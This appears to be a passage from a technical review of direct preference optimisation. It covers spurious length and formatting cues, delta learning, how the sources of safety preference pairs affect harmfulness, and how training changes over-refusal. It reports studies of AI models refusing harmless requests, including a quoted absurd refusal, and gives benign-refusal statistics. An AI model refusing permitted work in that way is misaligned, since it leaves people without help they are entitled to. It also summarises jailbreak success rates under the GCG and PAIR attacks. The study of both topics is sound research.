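In their theory, the squeezing effect comes from directions in which the loss curves sharply. The push against a rejected token grows fastest in these directions, and the trial move counteracts that growth. But the proof uses Ren and Sutherland's simplified setting and treats each push separately, so Razin and colleagues' objection applies here too. The experiments provide more direct evidence. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, sharpness-aware training raised the probability of the chosen responses and stopped the model's most confident responses from gaining more.

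Adding logits-SAM to DPO also improved Mistral 7B's answers, raising the Arena-Hard win rate from 19.0% to 23.1% and the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 13.1% to 13.9%. Adding it to Contrastive Preference Optimisation raised the AlpacaEval 2 rate from 9.0% to 13.3%. Luo and colleagues tried three values of $\rho$ and otherwise kept each baseline's settings, so logits-SAM had slightly more tuning than the baselines. Whether it helped depended on $\rho$. On HH-RLHF, the win rate against the SFT model was 70.5% with DPO alone, and with logits-SAM it was 72.3% at $\rho = 10^{-4}$ and 68.5% at $\rho = 10^{-3}$.

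They also repeated the experiment in which Gemma 2B IT refused less after training on its own refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 77.0%, a much smaller fall than Razin and colleagues found, which suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on training settings. The rate was 81.4% with logits-SAM and 93.2% with both logits-SAM and CHES filtering. They tested only harmful prompts, so the higher rates could partly reflect a greater tendency to refuse in general.

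### Treating low-margin pairs separately

Chen and colleagues use ordinary DPO for most pairs. When the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses differ by at most 3, they instead use ComPO, the random-search method mentioned in the previous section. ComPO tests 1,600 to 1,800 changes to the output layer, then moves the weights towards the changes that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and away from the others. Each update alters only about 1% of the layer's weights, and ComPO skips the update if too few changes meet both conditions.

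Llama 3 8B Instruct had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 35.8% after ComPO on just 100 low-margin pairs and DPO on the others, compared with 32.6% after DPO on all pairs. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the figures were 26.2% and 24.1%. However, the 26.2% matches the best of five runs reported elsewhere in the paper, and those runs averaged 25.0%. Mistral's Arena-Hard win rate fell from 14.4% to 10.5%, possibly because its answers were shorter.

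Leaving the low-margin pairs out of DPO seems to matter little. In two runs that used more random changes than the main experiment, a Mistral model reached a win rate of 27.0% when ComPO followed DPO on every pair, and 27.1% when the DPO stage left those pairs out. The gain therefore comes from the extra ComPO stage. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also argues against discarding difficult pairs, but handles them with a curriculum, which controls the order in which the model sees training examples.

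There is little evidence on how ComPO affects likelihood. In one run on a Llama pair, the chosen response's log-probability rose from −46.761 to −46.728 and the rejected one's fell from −47.410 to −47.520, as intended. But the chosen response became only about 3% more likely, and ComPO was training on this pair. ComPO also needs a lot of computation for so few pairs. The researchers used 30 GPUs, though each needed only about 23 GB of memory for Llama.

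### What remains after equal tuning

A new loss can appear better because its developers tuned it more carefully than they tuned DPO. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) found that DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO scored within 0.05 points of one another at their best settings. SimPO and length-normalised DPO did better than DPO on average across settings, which is useful to developers who can try only a few.

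Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, ran a larger comparison that included IPO, SimPO, ORPO and Cal-DPO. In the main experiments, on Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. After this tuning, every alternative did about as well as DPO or worse.

Losses that compare the two responses did better than losses that score each one separately, and this was the biggest difference in Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison. Cal-DPO scores each response separately, yet it kept chosen responses likely in Mouiche and Bahi's test. ORPO also worked better when Gorbatovski and colleagues removed its SFT term and ran SFT as a separate stage beforehand. They didn't test DPO-Shift, SquaredPO, logits-SAM, N-DPO or ComPO, so their results don't show whether those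 methods would keep their advantage over an equally well-tuned DPO.

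## What does the model learn from the difference between the two responses?

The model can learn anything that distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones, whether or not that difference is the reason for the labels. A labeller might prefer an answer because it is correct. If correct answers also tend to be longer or have more bullet points, the labels don't show which difference mattered, and learning to favour any of these features can lower the DPO loss.

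Suppose the chosen response is the longer one in 80% of pairs, and the model learns only to give the longer response a margin of $m$ over the shorter one. The average loss is lowest at $m = 1.39$, the same margin as when 80% of labellers prefer one response. The loss falls from 0.693 at $m = 0$ to 0.500 at this margin, although the model has learned nothing about correctness. With $\beta = 0.1$, this margin multiplies the odds of the longer response over the shorter one by about a million.

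Small differences can also grow during training. Suppose one model, with distribution $\pi_c$, writes every chosen response, and another, with distribution $\pi_r$, writes every rejected one. The best prediction of which response is the chosen one then depends on the ratio $\pi_c(y)/\pi_r(y)$ for each response. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, DPO therefore leads to

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi_c(y)}{\pi_r(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

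Suppose the two models differ only in that the first uses bullet points in 60% of its answers and the second in 50%. Training to the limit would multiply the reference model's odds of using bullet points by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model uses them half the time, the trained model would use them 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 69% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$. Training usually stops well before this limit.

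### Longer answers

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) provided the early evidence on length in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF and on summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in HH-RLHF and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. Yet the trained models' answers were about twice as long on average, and many were far longer than typical responses in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$ led to longer answers.

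Length explained 30–46% of the variation in implicit reward on answers that the trained models wrote themselves, but the implicit reward had little or no relation to length on the dataset's own responses. Testing the model only on the dataset's responses would therefore not have revealed this link to length.

To correct this, Park and colleagues subtracted a cost of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeated the DPO derivation. The resulting loss is

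$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta h + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer starts with a gradient weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. Training therefore relies more on the pairs that length alone would get wrong.

At the same $\beta$, this made answers much shorter with no significant change in win rate, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour long answers. These models also had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO models that wrote equally short answers because of a higher $\beta$, with gains close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on the summaries.

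In one two-epoch run, ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. The length-corrected run kept improving and finished with a higher win rate. This suggests that the length cue had kept the model from learning more useful ones, though the experiments covered only one small model.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to length, and reports a variant that shortens outputs by 10–40% while improving performance.

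### Learning from two mediocre responses

A model can also learn something useful from the contrast between two responses when neither is good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can improve beyond the quality of the chosen responses, as long as those are better than the rejected ones. This can happen even when SFT on the same chosen responses makes the model worse.

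They began with a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 on average before training:

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

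SFT moved the model towards the three headings in its examples. DPO taught it that more headings are better, and it eventually turned nearly every word into a heading. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that a preference pair teaches the model which way to change but not how far, which is useful for correctness but harmful for formatting.

The effect on general quality was smaller. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama, and its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The score instead fell to 62.7 when the model was trained with SFT on its own answers, and to 63.2 when the preference pairs were reversed.

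The largest test used Tülu 3, an openly documented model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had generated preference data with models of up to 72 billion parameters and had GPT-4o score the responses. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT model, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks, but replaced every pair with responses from two small models. They always marked the larger model's response as chosen:

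| Preference data | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu's average score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The best of these simple datasets matched the original, which cost about $10,000 in GPT-4o scoring alone. When GPT-4o relabelled the same pairs, its labels matched the size rule's 80.5% of the time, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave a similar average of 62.9.

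Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses, had a similar average score to Tülu but scored 63.1 on MATH, twice Tülu's 31.2, so Tülu could have learned mathematics from better answers. The Llama data are a cleaner test because Llama 3.2 3B scored slightly below Tülu on GSM8K (75.7 against 76.0). Training on its responses still raised Tülu's score to 81.5.

To explain these gains, Geng and colleagues analysed a linear classifier, the student, that learns from two others, the teachers. Each classifier is a vector, and its accuracy depends on its angle to the correct vector $\theta^*$. On average, preferring one teacher's labels to the other's moves the student along

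$$\theta_c - \theta_r$$

where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the worse one, both with length 1. This direction always has a positive component along $\theta^*$, because $\theta_c$ is closer to it. The rest of the direction comes from the teachers' errors, which do harm if they reinforce the student's own errors. With many dimensions, random errors are nearly at right angles to one another, so this seldom happens. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Training must also stop before the student absorbs too many of the teachers' errors.

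The result relies on treating the teachers' errors as random. Two language models may instead differ in habits that recur throughout the dataset.

### When one model writes every chosen response

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that using a single pair of models makes such habits a reliable guide to the label. Take any feature that a response either has or lacks, such as bullet points. Suppose a classifier picks the response with the feature, and guesses when both or neither have it. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen responses and a smaller share $p_r$ of rejected ones, the classifier's accuracy is

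$$P(\text{only chosen has it}) + \tfrac12 P(\text{both or neither}) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 (p_c - p_r)$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the classifier is right 80% of the time without using the content. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this figure. The formula doesn't require the two models to generate their responses independently, although the paper assumes they do.

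An average over the whole dataset can hide such a cue. If the larger model uses some format more often in mathematics and less often in code, the differences may cancel out. A language model can still exploit the cue because it can distinguish mathematics prompts from code prompts.

When responses come from many models and a judge picks the winner, the same model writes some chosen responses and some rejected ones, so its habits are less useful for predicting the label. Cues that correlate with quality remain, though. If stronger models generally write longer answers, length still predicts the label.

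Curci and colleagues tested this on the preference data for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which contain responses from many models, ranked by a judge. They kept the prompts and generated new responses with five different pairs of models, again marking the larger model's response as chosen. In a further dataset, nine models wrote the responses, and the researchers ranked the models by benchmark scores instead of judging each response. The table shows the average change over seven benchmarks, in percentage points:

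| Model trained | Many models with a judge | Single pairs (average of five) | Nine models without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The judged data were clearly better for the three smaller models, but for Mistral, the best single pair gave a gain of 0.80 points, which was larger than the gain from the judged data.

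The single-pair models learned to tell their training pairs apart more easily but improved less. The share of pairs with a positive margin was about 27% higher than with the judged data. Length was an obvious cue in some datasets. The chosen response was longer in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma 2 pairs, compared with 55% of the judged pairs. It was longer in only 44–48% of the OLMo 2 pairs, yet training on these also gave worse results on average than training on the judged data.

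Formatting was another cue. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features of answers to GSM8K problems, such as bold text and the marker before the final answer. The classifier scored a randomly selected chosen response above a randomly selected rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another. They didn't run this test on the judged data, so it doesn't show how much weaker the cues were there.

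They also did not remove the cues and retrain, so the evidence that the cues caused the poor results is indirect. The nine-model dataset used partly different models from the single pairs, which could explain some of its advantage. A closer comparison used a dataset that mixed the models from the single pairs. This mixed dataset beat the average single pair by 0.24 to 0.39 points for three models and did slightly worse for the fourth. Variety among the generators therefore seems to help a little, and much of the judged data's advantage probably has other causes.

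Both studies tested OLMo 2 models that had completed only SFT, but they got very different results. Geng and colleagues raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score by 5.0 points by training it to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses over Qwen 2.5 1.5B's, compared with 4.8 points for its original preference data. Curci and colleagues found an average change of −0.14 for the 1-billion-parameter model with single pairs, compared with +4.80 for the original data. The studies differed in generators, benchmarks and model size, so it isn't clear which of these matters. Delta learning can work well, but developers can't assume it will work with any two models.

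### Safety pairs from one model or several

For safety training, mixing sources can do more harm than good. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways to make preference pairs, using six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model with SFT on 50,000 general examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, then with DPO on pairs for 10,000 prompts.

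In the fully self-generated data, the model wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst. Two other datasets used the same reward model to pick from pooled responses. One pool came from the six models in the study, and the other added GPT-4o and four larger open models. In three more datasets, the rejected response was always the model's own, and the chosen one came from GPT-4o, a larger open model or the original human-labelled dataset. The last was the human-labelled dataset itself.

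After training on safety prompts, Wang and colleagues tested each model on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks:

| Source of the pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own responses only | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |
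| Pool of 11 models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
| Pool of 6 models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
| Human-labelled dataset | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| GPT-4o over own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| Larger model over own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Human-chosen over own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |

Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for every model. Experiments with prompts from HH-RLHF showed the same pattern.

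Using data from several models made almost no difference to general performance in the paper's results, although its abstract says that it improves performance. After training on UltraFeedback prompts, each model's average score on five knowledge and reasoning tests varied by no more than two points across the datasets. Scores on individual tests varied more. Mistral v0.3 scored 50% on TruthfulQA and 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, compared with 39% and 43% when it was trained only on its own responses.

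The training loss helps explain the safety results. When GPT-4o's responses were always the chosen ones, the loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps. A linear classifier also separated GPT-4o's responses from the model's own with almost no overlap in scores, while the scores for chosen and rejected responses in self-generated pairs overlapped much more. A model can therefore lower the loss by learning to sound like GPT-4o, without learning which requests are dangerous.

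Wang and colleagues couldn't identify the cue. Training on pairs of human-chosen and self-generated responses had led to an attack rate of 51%. The rate was 49% when they matched the average lengths of the two kinds of response, 60% when they removed stray formatting such as leftover speaker labels, and 53% when they matched how relevant the responses were to the prompt.

The labels may also have contributed, because in the three worst datasets the outside response was always labelled as chosen, even if the model's own was safer. Comparing self-generated pairs with pairs from the pool of 11 models avoids this problem, because the same reward model ranked both. Self-generated pairs still did better, by 10 to 15 points for three of the models but only 2 or 3 points for the other three, which is too small to mean much with 100 requests. The penalty for always choosing GPT-4o's response was much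 larger, at 29 to 49 points.

Self-generated data do not guarantee safety, as the earlier experiment with pairs of refusals showed. Wang and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so their results don't show whether the safer models also refused harmless ones.

### Is a good chosen response enough?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, while the quality of the rejected ones matters less. It cites experiments in which pairing the best of several answers with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. On this account, a large difference in quality between the two responses helps mainly because the chosen response tends to be better in such pairs.

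Geng and colleagues varied both the quality of the chosen responses and the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected ones. They made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. Tülu's results improved as the average gap in scores grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Better chosen responses also helped, but only until they were about as good as Tülu's own. Tülu gained more from DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model than from SFT on responses from the largest one, though it had already had SFT on strong data.

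*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also finds that making the rejected response ever worse brings little benefit. The paper says it is unreasonable to expect much better responses than those in the data, but the GSM8K result shows that a model can surpass its chosen responses at least somewhat.

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical argument for training on better samples. If training could adjust each response separately, one DPO step would raise a response's probability only when its actual win rate exceeds the rate that the implicit rewards predict. For example, a response that wins 80% of its comparisons would become more likely if the predicted rate were 60%, and less likely if it were 90%. A response that never appears in the data gets no such correction, so sampling good responses more often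 gives training more chances to raise their probability.

In a simplified model with numerical responses, they also found that choosing the best of several samples strengthens the gradient, especially when the policy is far from the target. However, the probabilities of real responses don't change independently. When they trained a language model on one pair, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. When they trained on a large set of pairs, many chosen responses became less likely.

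Kim and colleagues then trained Tülu 3 8B SFT on UltraFeedback, replacing the chosen responses with the best of the model's own samples, according to a reward model. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons with one trained on the original pairs, and 58.6% after another round with fresh samples. The first gain is small, and the second came after more training. The new chosen responses were both on-policy and higher-scoring, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

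*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) addresses the choice of rejected responses. Some developers look for the largest possible contrast, and others for pairs with minimal differences. The paper instead derives an ideal distribution from the policy that developers want to reach, $\pi^*$, assuming that the chosen responses come from the reference model. Its condition is equivalent to

$$\pi_l(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

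where $\pi_l$ is the distribution of rejected responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, if $\pi^*$ makes a response ten times as likely, the last factor is only 0.79. The ideal rejected responses are therefore close to ordinary samples from the reference model. This is the reverse of the bullet-point example, where a small difference between two sources became a large change in the policy. The result assumes enough data to detect such slight differences, which would be hard to achieve in practice.

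### Pairs that are too similar or too different

Across their models and datasets, Wang and colleagues found the lowest attack rates when a linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses moderately well. Rates were higher when separation was either nearly perfect or poor. The datasets differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that separability caused the pattern, but there are good reasons to expect problems at both extremes.

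When two responses are similar in quality, the judge's label is more likely to be wrong. The work on CHES scores showed that when the model also represents them similarly, training it to make the rejected response less likely can make the chosen one less likely too. Geng and colleagues saw a related failure when they trained Tülu on chosen responses from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Both responses became less likely, and Tülu performed worse than before DPO. Since both were much better than Tülu's own answers, training may have suppressed good behaviour along with the small differences between them.

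*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* measures how similar two responses are by the gap between the judge's scores. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, the set with the largest gaps gave the best results and the set with the smallest gaps the worst. About half the pairs in the dataset have a gap below 1 point, so discarding every close pair would waste a lot of data.

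MixDPO orders the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest. It trains on most of them with DPO, then switches to SFT on the chosen response for the 7,387 pairs with gaps below 0.5. This avoids pushing down a rejected response that is nearly as good as the chosen one. On AlpacaEval 2, MixDPO's length-adjusted win rate was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO. Its unadjusted rate was 36.7%, which suggests that its answers were long. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO did worse than DPO, with a win rate of 16.6% compared with 20.4%.

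The benefit depended on using SFT for only a few pairs. When the threshold was raised to 1, the length-adjusted rate dropped to 6.5%, and at 1.5 it was 3.8%, about the same as before preference training. Close pairs can therefore be useful, but treating too many of them as examples to imitate loses what the model would have learned from the contrast under DPO.

Very different responses carry the opposite risk, because an easy cue can bring the loss close to zero before the model learns anything harder. If length and formatting alone give a pair a margin of 4, its gradient weight falls from 0.5 to 0.02. The pair then has almost no further influence, even if the model hasn't learned why the chosen answer is correct. A large gap in judge scores doesn't necessarily cause this problem, since two responses can differ greatly in correctness but be similar in length and style. LLM-jp-4's filters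 address both risks by removing pairs with nearly equal scores and pairs with very different lengths.

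## Does DPO make models refuse more harmless requests?

DPO can make a model refuse more or fewer harmless requests, depending on the preference pairs and the starting model. The loss itself favours neither outcome. In the formula for the best policy, the probabilities for each prompt depend only on the rewards for that prompt, so pairs about harmful prompts would leave the answers to harmless ones unchanged. But a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on harmful prompts also affects its answers to harmless ones, and only experiments can show whether refusals of harmless prompts rise or fall.

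### Measuring over-refusal

XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, has 250 harmless prompts, all written by hand, and 200 harmful counterparts. For example, "What is fraud?" is harmless and "How do I commit fraud?" is harmful. OR-Bench is much larger because language models wrote it. One model produced harmful requests and rewrote them as borderline but harmless ones, and other models removed any that still seemed harmful, leaving about 80,000. In *POROver*, Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2025) tested models on a subset of 1,319 harmless prompts and another 655 harmful ones. Some of the prompts classed as harmless are debatable, such as a question about unsafe ways to dispose of household chemicals.

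The measured refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found that Qwen2.5 7B refused 0.8% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured a refusal rate of 52.3% for a Qwen2.5 model on a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts. Refusal rates on harmless prompts are therefore hard to compare across studies, and changes on a single test are more informative.

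Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. The simplest method is to search for phrases like "Sorry, I cannot", as *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does, but this can miss evasive answers. Many studies use a judge model instead. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judges sort each response into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The two judges' over-refusal rates for each model were almost perfectly correlated (0.990), but their rates of harmful answers were much less so (0.356). Most of their disagreements involved responses that added disclaimers or helped only indirectly.

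A model that refused 30% of all prompts at random would refuse 30% of harmless prompts and 30% of harmful ones. Training can change the gap between these two rates, which shows how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, or their overall level, which shows how readily it refuses.

### How open models compare

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models with downloadable weights. The table shows some of their results as percentages:

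| Model | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmful OR-Bench prompts given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04 | 0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3 | 0 | 29.7 |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7 | 1.6 | 11.7 |

Qwen2.5 7B did well on both kinds of prompt, so a model can be safe without over-refusing. Some refusals were absurd. When asked how to kill a Python process, Llama 2 declined to help "harm or kill any living being, including a Python process". Over-refusal was less common on BOLD, a set of ordinary prompts from Wikipedia, where Llama 3 8B refused 2.8% of prompts and Qwen2.5 7B refused 0.03%.

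The researchers report almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful answers (−0.03). But this figure depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model with high rates of both. Without Airavata, the correlation between the published OR-Bench rates is about −0.38. Models that refuse more harmless prompts may therefore tend to give fewer harmful answers, though there are too few models to be sure.

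They also argue that refusal habits are stable within a family of models and come mainly from post-training. Qwen's rates were consistently low, but Llama's OR-Bench rate fell by two-thirds between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The audit can't show how much DPO contributed, because the models differ in many other ways. It also leaves out proprietary models, and the newest models it tested are from the generation of Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, so it provides little evidence about models released in 2026.

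### The same pairs, different results

The most detailed evidence on DPO comes from *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models and tested them on AraSafe, a set of 12,077 human-written prompts, of which 10,823 are harmless and 1,254 are harmful.

The first experiments used SFT. When the training data contained only refusals of harmful prompts, the models soon refused most or all of the harmless test prompts too. Llama 3 8B went from refusing 10% of them to refusing all of them after ten updates, or about 320 examples. Qwen2.5 3B reached 83% after 30 updates. The study has no DPO run on refusals alone for comparison.

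Adding helpful answers to the training data prevented the collapse. The researchers tried several mixtures for each model and, from those that made it refuse at least 90% of harmful requests, kept the one that made it refuse the fewest harmless ones. For four of the five models, this was 95% helpful answers and 5% refusals.

They then ran DPO with 10,000 pairs for harmful prompts and 10,000 for harmless ones. For harmful prompts, the chosen response was a refusal and the rejected one a harmful answer. They tried two designs for the harmless prompts:

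- V1 pairs rank one helpful answer above another.
- V2 pairs rank a helpful answer above a refusal.

The table gives the benign refusal rate followed by the harmful refusal rate, in percent:

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DPO with V1 | After DPO with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 17.3 / 88.0 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 14.0 / 90.0 | 30.1 / 97.2 | – |
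| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 28.3 / 94.5 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.8 / 85.7 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 14.8 / 90.5 | 13.7 / 89.5 |

(The researchers could only estimate Fanar's V2 result from the other models, so the table omits it.)

With V2 pairs, DPO made Qwen 7B refuse fewer harmless prompts and slightly fewer harmful ones. Llama refused more of both, and its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose by nearly half. ALLaM's refusal rate fell by four percentage points on harmful prompts and hardly changed on harmless ones.

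DPO therefore mainly changed how readily the models refused, without making most of them better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. With V2, the gap between the rates widened only for Qwen 7B, from 73.8 to 75.8 points. Llama's gap narrowed from 70.8 to 64.9 points.

The two designs gave similar results, and Llama refused slightly more harmless prompts with V2, even though V2's pairs directly train the model away from refusing them. This may be because the harmless prompts came from a general preference collection. A model that already answers such prompts can easily rank the answer above the refusal, so the pair's gradient weight fades before the model has learned much about harmless prompts that look dangerous. SFT results from Xue and colleagues fit this explanation. Training on 248 harmless examples made from the harmful training prompts left much less over-refusal than training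 on about 22,000 general ones.

One Llama run with V1 pairs refused 74.8% of harmless prompts but only 89.3% of harmful ones. The two other V1 runs, which listed the same pairs in a different order in the training file, refused 28% and 29% of harmless prompts. The file order may not be the cause, because the training software reshuffled the pairs by default. The run shows that DPO can be unstable, but not that the V1 pairs caused this result.

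All the DPO runs used a single random seed. When the researchers repeated the selected SFT runs with three seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.6 points for the benign refusal rate and 1.1 points for the harmful refusal rate. The V2 results varied by less than a point between file orders. The changes in Llama and the Qwen models are much larger than these differences, so they are unlikely to be random variation, although the failed Llama run shows that DPO is sometimes less predictable. The SFT results may look slightly too good because the researchers selected those models by their scores on the same test prompts.

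Judge error is a bigger concern. Qwen3Guard, the model that labelled the responses, matched the final human labels on 88.7% of 300 audited responses. On a balanced part of that sample, its labels gave refusal rates of 16.7% for benign requests and 82.0% for harmful ones, while the human labels gave 23.3% and 76.7%. These errors are about as large as many of the changes after DPO. They should largely cancel when the same model is compared before and after training, unless DPO changed how often the judge mislabelled the model's responses.

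A lower refusal rate on harmful prompts doesn't always mean an equal rise in harmful answers. In the audit, 44 responses to harmful prompts were not effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful, and the other 19 were partial refusals, confused replies or safe alternatives.

### Pairs designed to reduce over-refusal

Karaman and colleagues had more success with pairs that targeted over-refusal directly. Their method, POROver, is for models that are already safe but refuse too much. They made such models by running SFT on GPT-4o's responses to general prompts and 20,000 harmful ones.

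For the harmless pairs, they gave each model OR-Bench prompts and kept only the prompts it refused. The model's refusal became the rejected response. GPT-4o then wrote eight answers to each prompt, a judge removed any refusals, and a reward model picked the most helpful remaining answer as the chosen response.

They also added pairs for harmful prompts, taking the safest of eight GPT-4o responses as chosen and the least safe as rejected. A safety classifier scored each response from 0 to 1. They used a prompt only if one response scored below a threshold $\tau$ and another above $1-\tau$, so a small $\tau$ kept only prompts whose chosen and rejected responses had very different scores.

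The table shows the results of DPO on these pairs, in percent. Safety here means the share of responses to harmful prompts that contain no disallowed content, whether or not the model refuses:

| Model and test | Benign refusal before DPO | Benign refusal after DPO | Safety before DPO | Safety after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, OR-Bench | 42.4 | 17.9 | 98.6 | 97.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest | 10.8 | 9.2 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
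| Phi-3 7B, OR-Bench | 45.2 | 15.0 | 98.5 | 97.9 |
| Phi-3 7B, XSTest | 7.2 | 6.0 | 100 | 100 |

On OR-Bench, over-refusal fell by more than half, while safety fell by less than one percentage point. Llama's 0.7-point drop amounts to about five of the 655 harmful prompts. The researchers report similar patterns in three other models.

Training without the harmful pairs significantly reduced safety, and the model answered only slightly more harmless prompts. With $\tau = 0.5$, which also admitted harmful prompts with little contrast between responses, the model stayed safe but still refused too many harmless prompts. Values of $\tau$ from 0.01 to 0.1 gave results that were similar to each other and better than those at 0.5.

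DPO may reduce safety more when someone is trying to break the model's defences. Karaman and colleagues tested two automated attacks on 100 harmful requests. GCG adds optimised text to the request, and PAIR uses another model to reword it. After DPO, GCG's success rate against Llama rose from 8% to 13%, and PAIR's from 16% to 22%. They describe the model's robustness as preserved. With so few requests, these increases could be chance, and Falcon 3 7B showed almost no change.

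Some of the improvement may also be specific to OR-Bench. The researchers removed the test prompts from the training data, but the remaining prompts came from the same generator. Llama's improvement on XSTest was only four prompts out of 250, although there was less over-refusal to correct on that benchmark. The study doesn't include SFT on the same GPT-4o answers, so it shows that preference pairs can reduce over-refusal but not that they work better than SFT.

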